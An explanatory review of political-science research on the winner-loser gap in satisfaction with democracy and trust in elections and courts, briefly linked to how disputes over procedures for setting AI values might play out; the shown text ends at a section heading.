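# The winner-loser gap in trust of elections and courts, and what it means for agreeing on a procedure to set AI values

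## What the winner-loser gap is and how it is measured

The winner-loser gap is the difference in how people who backed the winning side and people who backed the losing side rate an institution or procedure. New Zealand's 2017 general election is a clear example. While the two largest parties, Labour and National, were both still trying to form a government with a smaller party, their voters were about equally satisfied with the way the country's democracy worked, at 3.56 and 3.54 on a five-point scale. On 19 October the smaller party unexpectedly chose Labour. Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?*, found that National voters' satisfaction then dropped by 0.30 points while Labour voters' stayed the same, although the vote count and the rules had not changed.

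Political scientists have found this pattern in so many countries that *Sore losers on election night?* (Bäckström, 2025) ranks it among the most robust findings in the discipline. Its meaning is less settled, because people might judge a procedure by its quality or by what they expect to get from it. Researchers therefore distinguish procedural fairness from outcome favorability. Procedural fairness is how fair the way of reaching a decision is, or how fair people judge it to be, whatever the decision. Outcome favorability is how far the decision matches what a person wanted or gains from. The distinction also matters for any value-setting procedure, meaning a vote, an assembly or a public consultation that decides which values or rules an AI system is trained to follow. If fairness judgments only reflect expected outcomes, people who disagree about the values will also disagree about the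 procedure, and a vote will do less to settle the dispute than its organisers hope.

### Who counts as a loser

In most of this research, a loser is someone who voted for a party that ended up outside the government. *Losers' Consent* (Anderson, Blais and colleagues, 2005), the standard book on the subject, used this definition, and nearly everyone since has followed it.

The rule is easy to apply after a presidential election but takes more judgment in parliamentary systems with many parties. In 15 of the 35 elections that Tomic and colleagues compared, the parties announced a government during or after the interviews. The researchers counted voters interviewed before the announcement as winners if, on the day of the interview, their party seemed likely to govern or was taking part in coalition talks. They dropped 11 other elections because they could not tell who had won or was likely to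 govern. Nonvoters were neither winners nor losers, but they were about as dissatisfied as the losers.

The rule can also conflict with how voters see themselves. In Sweden's 2014 election, every other party had pledged not to work with the Sweden Democrats, a radical right party, so its voters were losers by definition. But the party's vote share had just risen from 5.7% to 12.9%, and Bäckström notes that its voters clearly did not see themselves as losers. Plescia (2019), in *On the Subjectivity of the Experience of Victory*, asked voters in Austria, Canada, Germany and Spain whether their party had won. Voters felt like winners when their party entered government, and about as strongly when it had gained votes since the last election. Their prior expectations also changed how they felt about the same result. In Austria and Germany, where coalitions are normal, it was harder to say who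 had won.

There are at least three ways to code a winner: by who governs, by who gained, or by who feels victorious. *Are People More Satisfied with Democracy When They Feel They Won* (Daoust, Plescia and Blais, 2021) checked whether the choice matters, using seven elections in Canada, Germany and Spain. Among people who voted for a governing party, 92.6% felt they had won, compared with 15.6% of those who voted for the opposition. On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction rose by 0.091 from before the election to after it among government voters who felt they had won. Among opposition voters, it rose by 0.017 for those who felt they had won and 0.015 for those who felt they had lost, so the feeling made almost no difference. These results support the usual coding by who governs fairly well, at least for satisfaction, but they come from only seven elections in three established democracies.

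The public doesn't vote on court rulings, so a winner is someone who wanted the ruling the judges gave.

### Three ratings that measure different things

Most of the evidence concerns satisfaction with democracy. Interviewers ask respondents some version of "how satisfied are you with the way democracy works" in their country, and the answer scale varies by survey (0 to 10 in the European Social Survey, 1 to 5 in the New Zealand study). The question is vague, and Tomic and colleagues warn that the answers also reflect how the economy is doing and what people think of the present government, which an election changes.

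American researchers more often ask whether officials counted the votes correctly. This question is much narrower and, unlike one about satisfaction, has a correct answer that is the same for both parties' voters. People's answers still change with the result. Donald Trump claimed before the 2016 presidential election that it was rigged, and then he won. Sinclair, Smith and Tucker (2018), in *Many Democrats think that the 2016 election result was rigged*, found that Republicans' confidence in the vote rose afterwards and Democrats' fell. The rise among the winning party's supporters is called the winner effect, and according to *It’s Largely a Rigged System* (2018), it reduced the effect of politicians' warnings before the election.

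For courts, pollsters ask whether people approve of what the judges are doing or whether they trust the institution. These questions sound alike, and researchers have struggled with the difference for half a century. In the 1960s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support. Specific support is approval of what an institution is currently doing. Diffuse support, which scholars of courts usually call legitimacy, is commitment to an institution or its rules that does not depend on liking its latest decisions. Easton described diffuse support as a reservoir of goodwill that builds up over years and that people draw on when a decision goes against them. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), he asked whether Watergate was moving Americans from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, which would be a much larger change in attitude.

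Diffuse and specific support are harder to tell apart in a survey than to define. Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus, who studied opinion of the US Supreme Court in the 1960s, defined diffuse support as the belief that a court "carries out its overall responsibilities in an impartial and competent fashion". Easton pointed out that this belief could equally be a judgment of the court's performance, and so specific support, which would explain why their measure tracked people's policy views so closely.

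In *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, Menzner and Schweizer (2026) tested Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support, using eight questions that a German panel answered over 29 waves between 2016 and 2024. If these were two separate kinds of support, the answers should have formed two clusters, but they mostly formed one. People who scored high on one question tended to score high on the others, and satisfaction with democracy was in the middle of the range, between rating the chancellor and rejecting dictatorship. The results don't entirely refute Easton, because the most diffuse questions fitted the single cluster poorly, with loadings of 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for trust in parliament and government (a loading of 1 would be a perfect fit). But a fall in either kind of support tended to predict a fall in the other, and there was only limited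 evidence that diffuse support cushions a fall in specific support. It is probably safer to use "specific" and "diffuse" as labels for survey questions than to treat them as two separate kinds of support.

Using one rating as a stand-in for another is therefore risky. Someone can be dissatisfied with how democracy works because of the economy and still have no doubt that the votes were counted correctly.

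### Why losers matter to the theory

Researchers became interested in election losers because they worried about political stability. Richard Nadeau and André Blais (1993) described this worry in *Accepting the Election Outcome*, a short article about Canada's 1988 federal election. The Conservative government had signed a free trade agreement with the United States. Both opposition parties were against it, and the Liberal majority in the Senate held up the bill until voters could decide. In the last week of the campaign, 45% of Canadians opposed the agreement and 42% supported it. The Conservatives won and could argue that they had a mandate. Nadeau and Blais asked Canadians afterwards whether the people had given the government the right to go ahead with the agreement. According to *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, a later study of the Brexit referendum, 93% of winners and 58% of losers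 said yes.

Nadeau and Blais considered the 58% the most important figure. Winners have every reason to like a system that has just given them what they wanted, but electoral democracy survives only if many losers also recognise the procedure as legitimate despite a result they think is bad. They found that political participation helped, with the share of losers who granted the government its right rising from 42% among the least active to 61% among the most active. They acknowledged that they had measured acceptance only once, after the election, so they could not show how far the election itself had changed anybody's mind.

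*Losers' Consent*, by Christopher Anderson, Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug, turned this into a general theory. They argued that a democracy is in danger when its losers withhold consent, which is the willingness to accept a result and obey the government or ruling it produces. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that hosted the project, they compared 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries and found losers less supportive on every dimension, including belief in democracy's core principles. Later writers have added winners' restraint, the willingness of the winning side to respect limits on its own power. Tomic and colleagues think it may now matter more than losers' consent, because elected governments themselves do much of the damage to democracies.

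Nadeau and Blais had asked about something close to decision acceptance, the willingness to go along with a decision whether or not one likes it. Most later research, starting with a 1997 paper by Anderson and Guillory, measured satisfaction with democracy instead, largely because nearly every national survey includes that question, which makes countries easy to compare. Many writers then treated dissatisfied losers as losers who did not consent. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, object that a person can be dissatisfied without wanting to contest the result, and they return to asking about acceptance directly.

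### From a gap to an effect

At its simplest the gap is a subtraction, the winners' average rating minus the losers'. But winners and losers also differ in age, schooling and much else, so researchers usually estimate the gap with a regression:

rating = constant + gap × winner + controls + error

or, for respondent *i*,

*yᵢ = a + g·Wᵢ + b·Xᵢ + eᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is the respondent's rating, *Wᵢ* is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, *Xᵢ* stands for the controls (each with its own weight in *b*), and *eᵢ* is the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain. The term *g·Wᵢ* is zero for a loser and *g* for a winner, so *g* is the gap between winners and losers who are alike on the controls. When the data cover many elections, researchers also give each election its own constant, so that they compare winners and losers within the same election.

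The size of the estimated gap depends on which controls are included in *X*. Tomic and colleagues found a satisfaction gap of 0.33 on the five-point scale after controlling for age, gender, education, political interest and ideological extremity. The gap shrank to 0.19 when they also controlled for the size of the party a person had voted for. Large parties enter government more often, and belonging to a large camp seems to make people more satisfied in its own right. The larger figure therefore better describes how far apart the two camps are, while the smaller one comes closer to the effect of being in government. The gap also varied with affective polarization (warmth toward one's own party combined with dislike of the others), from close to zero among people with low levels to about half a point among those with the highest.

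Even with good controls, *g* from a single survey is only a difference between two groups of people. It does not show that losing made anybody less satisfied. Take two invented countries with ratings from 0 to 10:

| | Before the election | After the election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, winners | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Country A, losers | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Country B, winners | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
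| Country B, losers | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

A survey taken after the election finds a gap of 1.0 in both places. The losers in A became less satisfied when they lost, while those in B had been less satisfied all along, perhaps because people who distrust the system tend to vote for parties that seldom govern. Only the "before" column distinguishes the two cases, and to fill it in researchers need a panel survey, which interviews the same people before and after the election. They then subtract the losers' change from the winners' change, which gives 0 − (−1.0) = 1.0 in A and 0 − 0 = 0 in B. Daoust and colleagues did a version of this in their seven elections by controlling for each person's earlier rating.

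A zero like B's may reflect an earlier defeat, though. If B's losers had also lost the previous election, they may have lowered their rating of democracy then and not lowered it further after the new defeat. Bäckström's results fit this explanation. He studied 21 European elections that happened to be decided while the European Social Survey was conducting interviews. Where the government won again, the gap existed before the result and stayed about the same. Where the government changed, supporters of the ousted parties were still more satisfied in the first month, and the gap reversed only some weeks later. The timing of interviews therefore matters a good deal. Daoust and colleagues held their second round within about two weeks of the vote, which may partly explain why their opposition voters' views had hardly changed.

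Bäckström's design and the New Zealand study both avoid having to interview anyone twice. If a result arrives during a survey, people interviewed before it can be compared with people interviewed after it. In New Zealand, 1,019 respondents were interviewed before the coalition announcement and 789 after it. The comparison is fair only if the date of the interview is as good as random, and it never quite is, since some people are easier to reach than others. Tomic and colleagues therefore controlled for age, education, sex and political interest. It also helped that the announcement was a surprise. The party that came first had ended up in government after every earlier election under the country's proportional system, so National voters had little reason to adjust their opinions in advance.

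That makes it hard to argue that National's voters had been unhappy all along, but it doesn't explain why they became unhappy. Some may have engaged in motivated reasoning, weighing the evidence to support what they already wanted to believe, and looked for faults in a system that had given them a prime minister they didn't want. Others may have had a real complaint about the procedure, because their party had come first and a much smaller one had then picked the government. Labour voters had watched the same thing happen and did not rate democracy lower, which suggests that the result mattered more than the rule, though pleasure at winning could have hidden doubts about the method. Telling these two kinds of National voter apart would require changing the rule and the result separately, which no real election allows.

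## How large the gap is across democracies and how it has grown

Researchers can compare countries to see whether election rules affect the size of the gap. Anderson and Guillory (1997), in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy*, matched survey answers from eleven European democracies with political scientist Arend Lijphart's index of how countries divide power. The index places each democracy between two models. In a majoritarian democracy, such as the United Kingdom, one party usually wins most of the seats and governs alone. In a consensual democracy, such as the Netherlands, seats closely follow votes, several parties govern together, and the cabinet has to bargain with parliament.

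Losers were less satisfied than winners with the way democracy worked, but they were more satisfied in consensual countries than in majoritarian ones. Winners tended to be more satisfied the more majoritarian their country was, so the gap was narrower in consensual countries. *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap* (van der Meer and Kern, 2019), a review of two decades of research on the question, reports that Lijphart later put the difference between a typical consensual and a typical majoritarian democracy at more than 16 percentage points.

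### Why sharing power should help losers

The usual explanation is that losers give up less in a consensual democracy. The UK Independence Party won 12.6% of the British vote in 2015 but less than 0.2% of the seats in parliament, while the Dutch Freedom Party won 13.1% of the vote in 2017 and 13.3% of the seats. Neither party entered government, but Freedom Party voters had many more members of parliament to argue for them. Farrer and Zingher (2018) attribute the difference to the number of winners, because a first-past-the-post district has only one, while proportional representation spreads the seats among more parties.

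Coalition government gives parties another reason to treat their opponents decently, because an opponent today may be a partner after the next election. Courts also protect losers. Dawson (2026) argues in *The development of the winner-loser gap* that independent judges stop an elected government from exercising unchecked power, so the winners "do not literally get to take all". But these limits mean that winners have to compromise with partners and may see judges block their policies, which may be why Anderson and Guillory found them happier under majority rule.

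The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker for individual institutions. Van der Meer and Kern found several studies in which the gap was smaller in consensual systems overall, and others in which the type of system made no difference. Researchers disagree most about the voting system. Some found that proportional representation narrowed the gap, others found an effect only for broad coalitions and direct democracy, and others found no effect.

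The gap in consensual countries may be narrow partly because of how winners are defined. One study in the review found that voters for a junior coalition partner were no more satisfied than voters for an opposition party with seats in parliament. Satisfaction depended on whether a voter's party had any seats and whether it led the government. Consensual countries have many junior partners, whose voters count as winners but feel little of the benefit.

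### Differences among European countries

Martini and Quaranta's *Political support among winners and losers* (2019) repeated the 1997 comparison on a much larger scale, with 294,647 respondents in 30 European countries between 2002 and 2015. On a scale from 0 to 10, losers rated the way democracy worked 0.70 points lower than comparable winners did, and their trust in parliament 0.64 points lower. The gap in satisfaction with democracy ranged from 0.22 to 1.28 points across countries. The Netherlands, Switzerland, Finland and Belgium had some of the narrowest gaps, and Cyprus, Hungary, Croatia, France and Spain had the widest.

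Each extra point on the power-sharing index went with a satisfaction gap 0.17 points smaller, about a quarter of the average gap. Losers' ratings were roughly a full point higher at the consensual end of the index than at the majoritarian end, while winners' ratings hardly changed. This supports Anderson and Guillory's finding about losers, but not their finding that winners are happier under majority rule.

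The study also found that good government, measured by the rule of law, corruption and the effectiveness of the civil service, did not narrow the gap. In well-run countries both winners and losers were more satisfied, by about the same amount. The economy did not affect the gap either.

Nadeau, Daoust and Dassonneville (2023), in *Winning, Losing, and the Quality of Democracy*, reached a different conclusion using surveys from 163 elections in 51 countries between 1996 and 2018. They looked at the quality of electoral democracy and found a narrower gap where democracy was well established. Losers there were more satisfied than losers elsewhere, and winners were less satisfied with their victory. The results need not conflict, because Martini and Quaranta studied only stable European democracies, which differ less in how well they run elections, and having a competent civil service is different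 from holding clean elections. The 2023 study also covered a wider range of countries and used surveys taken around election time, when a win or a loss is fresh.

One possible reason a victory means less in a better democracy is that the winner cannot change the rules or punish opponents. PRIO's account of *Losers' Consent* offers another reason, that people in new democracies have not yet learned to lose. The book found that voters for the former ruling Communist parties were less supportive of the democratic system. Those voters had lost a regime as well as an election, so inexperience with elections may not be the whole explanation.

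### What comparisons between countries cannot show

Dutch losers are more content than French ones, but French losers would not necessarily become more content if France adopted Dutch rules. The two countries differ in many other ways, and statistical controls only cover the differences that researchers measured. Causation may also run the other way, with countries whose parties already trust one another being more willing to share power.

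A better test follows the same country as its institutions change. Martini and Quaranta also did this, and found that a country's gap did not narrow when the country became more consensual. This is a weak reason to doubt that institutions cause the differences between countries. Few countries ever replace their electoral system, as van der Meer and Kern point out, and the small changes most of them go through, such as an extra party in the cabinet, may be too minor to affect anybody's satisfaction.

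New Zealand is the best-known exception. It switched from majoritarian to proportional elections in the 1990s, and its voters rated the political system as more responsive in 1996, after the reform, than in 1993. Their trust in government did not rise in the same way. Another single-country study, cited by Martini and Quaranta, found that losers' consent increased after a similar switch. These results favour the institutional account, but a few elections in one country are not enough to separate the effect of the new rules from the effects of everything else that happened in those years.

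A country's winner-loser gap also isn't the same as the effect of losing an election there. *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* applied the method of the New Zealand coalition study to Norway in 1997, the Netherlands in 2012 and Iceland in 2017. Learning who would govern had no detectable effect on satisfaction. All three countries are used to coalitions, so the stakes may have been low. The effect may also take time to appear, since Bäckström found that a new gap took some weeks to form.

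The gap seems to last once it has formed. *As time goes by, the same sentiments apply?* (Nemčok and Wass, 2021) found it relatively stable through the electoral cycle under various electoral systems. This helps when comparing surveys from different years, because most surveys do not take place just after an election.

### Three decades of growth

Stephen Dawson, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, made the largest such comparison so far. His April 2026 working paper combines seven international survey projects, including the European Social Survey and its counterparts in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It covers 1.24 million answers from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024, about 934,000 of them from winners and losers and the rest from nonvoters. The projects use different answer scales, so Dawson converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a difference of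 0.01 is one percentage point.

He then estimated the trend in two steps. In the first step he ran a separate regression for each year *t*:

*satisfactionᵢ = aₜ + gₜ·Wᵢ + bₜ·Xᵢ + country + eᵢ*

This is the usual equation for the gap, with age, gender and education as the controls and a separate baseline for each country. It gives one gap, *gₜ*, for every year. In the second step he fitted a straight line through these yearly gaps:

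*gₜ = d₀ + d₁·year + uₜ*

The slope *d₁* is the average change in the gap per year. Some years have few surveys and therefore imprecise estimates, so Dawson weighted each year by one divided by the square of its standard error. This weighting matters a lot for the early years, when the estimated gap was 7.4 points in 2000, 1.3 in 2001 and 10.9 in 2003. Changes in the mix of countries and surveys probably explain these swings, which are surely too large to reflect opinion alone.

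The satisfaction gap between winners and losers almost doubled over the whole period, from 5.5 to 10.3 percentage points, with the trend line rising by about 0.17 points a year. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 29 points, so even the larger gap is only about a third of a standard deviation, and many losers are more satisfied than many winners. Across countries and years, the average gap ranged from losers being 18 points more satisfied to winners being 51 points more satisfied.

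International surveys cover some democracies far more often than others, so Dawson checked whether a few countries had produced the trend. When he weighted countries by population, the slope was 0.0014. When he counted every democracy without a survey as having no gap, it was 0.0016. The second figure is less reassuring because fewer countries had surveys in the early years, so the assumption lowers the early gaps more than the later ones and makes the line steeper. The trend also held when he left out each survey project in turn.

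On average, the gap grew because losers became less satisfied, while winners were about as satisfied at the end of the period as at the beginning. Nonvoters also became less satisfied. Losers' satisfaction has fallen so far that it is becoming hard to distinguish from that of nonvoters.

Dawson's surveys interviewed new respondents each time, so the "losers" are not a fixed group of people. In the United States, where the presidency often changes hands, the losers in one survey are largely the winners in another. In Hungary, Turkey and South Africa, the same camp lost repeatedly. The gap grew most in countries where governments seldom changed, which suggests that part of the trend may come from people becoming less satisfied each time they lose. *Losers' Consent* had found an especially large drop in support after a second consecutive defeat. Dawson says his data cannot separate the effect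 of repeated losing from the effect of democratic decline.

### How much weaker institutions explain

Dawson tested two explanations for the gap's growth. One is that governments have weakened the institutions that protect minorities, so losing now does more harm than it used to. The other is that voters have come to dislike the other side more, so losing may feel worse even when it does the same harm. He used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a trend is explained by a third factor that is changing at the same time.

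For democratic institutions the calculation goes as follows. He took the gap in each country and year, 892 of them in all, and an index from V-Dem, a research project whose experts rate countries on free expression, free association, voting rights and the quality of elections. He estimated how fast the index had changed within countries. He then estimated how the gap varied with the index when the year was held constant. A full point on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a gap 0.36 smaller. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the yearly growth that runs through institutions:

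*(yearly change in the index) × (effect of the index on the gap) = 0.00045*

The gap grew by 0.00165 a year in this analysis, and institutions account for 0.00045 of that, or 27% (95% confidence interval 15% to 47%). Over three decades, this comes to a little over one point of the nearly five by which the gap grew. It also implies that the index fell only slightly within countries, by about 0.04 on average over the period.

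The equations give each country its own baseline, so the analysis compares countries with their own past and avoids the main weakness of the cross-country studies. It still assumes that nothing else moved both the institutions and the gap. If a leader weakened the courts and also enraged the opposition with his rhetoric, the estimated effect of the institutions would include some of the anger that his rhetoric caused. The index is also an incomplete measure of Dawson's theory. He argues that independent courts protect losers, but the index mostly covers elections and political freedoms.

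Polarization had no clear effect. The same calculation gave it a share of 17%, with an interval from −14% to 57%. V-Dem's rating of how far a society has split into hostile camps did rise, but the gap did not reliably widen in the countries and years where the rating rose. Dawson found no clearer effect with a measure based on voters' own ratings of the parties, which was available for 201 country-years.

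Dawson's abstract calls institutions the more likely cause, but the estimates don't show that polarization matters less, because the interval for polarization contains the whole interval for institutions. A national average of polarization may also be too crude to capture its effect, since the New Zealand study found a wider gap among polarized individuals. Institutions leave nearly three-quarters of the growth in the gap unexplained.

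Countries with the same trend can also have got there by different routes, as four of Dawson's cases show:

| | Winners' satisfaction | Losers' satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Rose | Rose about as much | Shrank slightly |
| United States | Fell a little more than losers' | Fell | Shrank slightly |
| Poland | Rose | Stayed about the same | Grew |
| United Kingdom | Stayed about the same | Fell | Grew |

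The United States and South Korea look similar by the gap alone, although Americans on both sides were becoming less satisfied and South Koreans more satisfied. Dawson warns that the figures for single countries are noisy, but a narrow gap is clearly not always a good sign.

Bäckström's *From Sore Losers to Overly Optimistic Winners* attributes more of the gap to winners, and Poland fits that argument. The paper used expert ratings of democracy in 33 European countries to predict how satisfied people should be with it, then measured how far winners and losers departed from the prediction. When governments were damaging democracy, losers' satisfaction fell roughly in line with the ratings, but winners became more satisfied. Surveys that followed the same Poles over time gave similar results.

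Bäckström and Dawson agree that the gap widens when democracy declines. They disagree about whose trust changes, partly because Dawson averages over all democracies while Bäckström singles out periods of decline. If Bäckström is right, a wide gap in such a period may mean that losers are judging the system fairly accurately while winners no longer notice its faults. But expert ratings are also opinions, and experts who dislike a government may share the losers' view of it.

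### A gap in trust in strangers

Losing a national election may also affect how people see each other. Mark Williamson of McGill University and seven colleagues studied surveys of more than 30,000 people from six national and 11 subnational election campaigns in Canada between 2004 and 2024 (McGill University, *Supporters of losing political parties express less trust in fellow citizens*, 2026). Interviewers asked people during the campaign how they intended to vote, and after the election whether they trusted most people or felt they had to be careful.

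Dolan (2026) reports in *Losing an election is associated with lower social trust among polarized voters* that after national elections, supporters of losing parties were about 3.8 percentage points less likely to express trust than supporters of the winning party. The gap was about six points between supporters of the two leading parties, almost ten among losers who had confidently expected to win, and about ten among voters who strongly disliked the other parties. Dolan found no meaningful gap after provincial and district elections.

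They think a national result tells voters how many of their fellow citizens share their views. People tend to trust those who resemble them, so a loser who learns that most of the country voted differently may trust strangers less. A provincial result tells voters less about the country as a whole. *Social trust and the winner-loser gap* (2024) had already proposed much the same mechanism.

The details fit this explanation less well. The gap appeared mainly in 2019 and 2021, when the Conservatives lost to the Liberals despite winning slightly more votes nationwide. Conservative voters who were counting like-minded Canadians would have found that they were the largest group, so they may have been reacting to who governed instead. The parties' supporters may also have already differed in how far they trusted strangers before either election. Polarization was highest in those two years, which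 fits the finding about voters who disliked the other parties, but two elections with the same winner and runner-up are not enough to separate these explanations.

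## Why losing lowers trust

Voters whose party has lost might trust the political system less for several reasons, and any remedy would depend on the reason. If they are only in a bad mood, the gap should fade by itself. If they expect the new government to harm them, their trust should recover only when the government proves them wrong or loses power. If they are repeating what their party's leaders tell them, their trust depends largely on what those leaders say.

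### Four explanations and what they predict

The most straightforward explanation is that losers expect worse policy. The new government will pass laws they didn't want, so they get less out of the system than winners do. Bäckström treats this as a matter of distance between a voter's preferences and the government's platform. If both have a position on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, a simple version of the idea is:

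*satisfaction = a − c × |voter's position − government's position|*

Here *a* is the satisfaction of someone who agrees with the government completely, and *c* is how much each point of distance lowers it. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and a voter at 3 backs a party that loses. A government at 4 lowers this voter's satisfaction by 0.2, while a government at 8 lowers it by 1.0. So this explanation predicts a large drop among losers who disagree strongly with the new government and hardly any among those who nearly agree with it. It also fits the narrower gaps in consensual countries, where policy probably ends up closer to what the losers wanted.

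Losing also makes people who identify with a party angry or disappointed, because they take its defeat personally, much as sports fans do. They may direct those feelings at the political system because it produced the defeat. On this explanation, losers' answers to interviewers mostly reflect how they feel, not a conclusion about democracy.

Losing can lower trust through motivated reasoning. A flaw in the procedure would explain a defeat without reflecting badly on the losing party or its voters, so losers have a reason to look for one. Kern, Marien and Muradova, in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, argue that people who keep losing have strong incentives to blame the decision-making procedure. Miller, Farhart and Saunders (2026), in *Losers' Conspiracy*, expect losers to think more conspiratorially after an election than before it, because they want an explanation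 that protects their self-esteem. Winners have the opposite motive and look for reasons to think the result was right. Both sides readily accept arguments that support their view and work harder to refute those that don't, so the same news coverage can push them further apart.

Finally, voters may take their opinions from their party's leaders. Few people have watched a vote count or sat in on coalition talks, so most rely on sources they trust, and defeated politicians are usually gloomier than victorious ones. Bäckström cites research showing that even in Denmark, one of the world's most robust democracies, losing candidates doubted the fairness of elections more than winning candidates did. Friends can have a similar influence, since people tend to spend time with others who vote as they do.

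The explanations differ in when they expect the gap to appear and in whom they expect to react most:

| Explanation | When the gap should appear | Who should react most |
|---|---|---|
| Losers expect worse policy | When voters learn who will govern, and further as its plans become clear | Voters who disagree most with the government |
| Losing hurts | At once, and then it should fade | Voters most attached to their party |
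| Losers look for flaws | Mostly over weeks, as new information arrives | Voters with the strongest opinions beforehand |
| Losers follow their leaders | After the leaders have spoken | Voters who know least about politics |

An election sets off all of these processes together, which makes them hard to separate. Gärtner, Gavras and Schoen (2020), in *Up and Down With Voters’ Democratic Support*, describe losers as having to accept policies they dislike on top of the distress of losing. The people with the worst prospects are therefore also in the worst mood. Singh (2014), in *Voting for the winning party makes people happier with democracy*, gives both policy and emotion as reasons for the gap. He found that people who voted for a winning party got less satisfaction from the victory if that party wasn't their favourite. This finding doesn't separate the two reasons, because a second-choice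 party brings both less welcome policies and less joy.

### Changing moods without changing governments

The emotion explanation needs two things to be true. The result has to change people's mood, and their mood has to change how they rate democracy. As in any mediation analysis, the effect that runs through mood is the product of the two:

*(effect of the result on mood) × (effect of mood on satisfaction with democracy)*

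If either of these is zero, mood explains none of the gap. The evidence on the first is mixed. Stavrova (2026), in *Trajectories of psychological outcomes during the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, lists studies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom that found no significant change in the happiness or life satisfaction of winners and losers, though other research has found a change.

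Shane Singh, Patrick Fournier and Jason Roy tested the second in a 2026 article in the journal *Political Psychology*. They needed events that make people happy or sad but don't affect who governs, and they started with the 2022 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. According to the University of Georgia's *Winning feels good. Does it change how we feel about democracy?*, they surveyed people in the two teams' home regions, Cincinnati and Los Angeles, before and after the game. A 2022 conference summary, *Do Emotions Drive the Link Between Winning and Satisfaction with Democracy?*, adds that they surveyed the same people both times and registered their plans in advance, which leaves less room to pick out convenient results afterwards. Fans of the winning team felt better after the game, but their satisfaction with democracy didn't change meaningfully.

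The researchers repeated the study around the 2022 World Cup final between Argentina and France. Moods changed sharply, but satisfaction with democracy again stayed largely the same. The researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which some participants watched the cheerful "Hakuna Matata" scene from Disney's *The Lion King* and others watched the death of the hero's father. The first group reported feeling happier and the second sadder, but the clips had no effect on satisfaction with democracy.

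The Mufasa clip experiment matters most for understanding losers because the clip made people sad, whether or not they cared about sports. In the Super Bowl study, only the winning team's fans had a clear change of mood, so it mainly tests whether joy raises satisfaction.

Singh thinks satisfaction with democracy didn't change because people judge democracy by the policies they expect from it, and a football game doesn't affect those. But a football game also gives people no motive to find fault with the electoral system, and party leaders don't respond to one by criticizing democracy. Explanations based on motivated reasoning or leaders' statements would predict the same result. The studies are evidence against the mood explanation, but they don't show which of the other explanations is right.

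Singh told the University of Georgia that the team could "rule out irrelevant emotions as a driver", but this doesn't rule out emotions about the election itself. Someone who is sad about a cartoon lion knows why and has no reason to blame parliament, whereas someone who is angry about an election result might well blame the election. Some psychologists hold that emotions come from judging how an event affects one's needs, values and goals. If they are right, voters are often angry about a result because they expect the new government to do harm, so their anger is partly an effect of their policy concerns rather than a separate explanation for their lower trust.

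Some older evidence does support an effect of winning in itself. *Differentiating winners* (2012), a panel study of German voters, found that satisfaction with democracy depended most on whether a voter's party was in government. The researchers took this as a sign that policy matters. But winning a regional election also raised satisfaction with democracy beyond the region, which they attributed to the experience of being a winner. A simpler explanation may be that a party that wins a state also gains some influence over national policy, because state governments vote on many federal laws in the upper chamber, the Bundesrat.

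### How long a new gap takes to form

If a bad mood caused the gap, it should be widest just after the result. Bäckström's 21 elections are a good place to check.

Bäckström first had to decide when each result became definite. This took some care for Italy's 2006 election, in which about 24,000 of more than 38 million votes separated the two blocs. Romano Prodi claimed victory on 11 April, but the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, demanded recounts, and the country's highest court did not confirm the result until 19 April. Bäckström used the later date.

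He then fitted one line to the ratings from before the date and another to the ratings from after it. The gap between the two lines at that date is the immediate effect of the result. Losers showed no significant drop, whether he compared people over several months or only within 16 days of the result. Winners as a whole showed no significant rise. Winners who said they were interested in politics did become more satisfied, by about 0.6 points on the scale from 0 to 10, and this rise disappeared when he repeated the test with false dates before and after the real one.

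The rise among interested winners is probably real, but it is uncertain because Bäckström had predicted a change among all winners and losers and found one only in this group, and the estimate for the 16-day window rests on 991 people. The finding for losers is also limited, because the 16-day comparison could reliably detect only changes of nearly 0.4 standard deviations or more, about the size of the whole gap in an average democracy. The widest comparison could detect changes as small as a quarter of a standard deviation, so a large immediate drop among losers is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

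Bäckström also got similar results with questions about trust in politicians and other public officials. These should be more forward-looking than questions about "satisfaction", which may lead people to look back at the past few years instead of ahead to the new government.

The larger change came later, after a change of government. The old gap began to fade within two weeks, and a new one formed in the weeks after that. Trust in parliament changed in much the same way.

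If emotion were the explanation, disappointment should be strongest on election night and then wear off, but the losers' dissatisfaction grew over time. Motivated reasoning and leaders' statements both predict slow growth, and Bäckström looked for signs of each. If people were following their leaders, the gap should have opened most among those who knew little about politics. He did find that a substantial gap opened among people who spent little time on television news and newspapers, while the change among heavy news consumers was minor. The difference between the two groups was highly significant. If motivated reasoning were contributing, people with strong opinions should have moved apart more than moderates. They did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

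The evidence for leaders' statements is therefore the stronger of the two, although time spent with television and newspapers is only a rough measure of knowledge. It misses people who follow politics online, and it doesn't record whose statements people were following. American experiments on politicians' fraud claims test this explanation more directly.

The policy explanation fits the timing only if voters learn gradually what the new government will do. If they already knew, their satisfaction should have changed as soon as they learned who had won. But most voters don't know party platforms in detail, and a coalition often agrees its programme only after the election. As Bäckström points out, voters learn about a new government's intentions gradually, so the expectations of winners and losers could also diverge gradually. His data can't distinguish voters who are learning what the government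 will do from voters who are adopting their leaders' opinions. In practice the two overlap, because an opposition leader who says that the new government is going to cut pensions both informs her supporters about policy and tells them what to think of it.

### Three announcements that changed nothing

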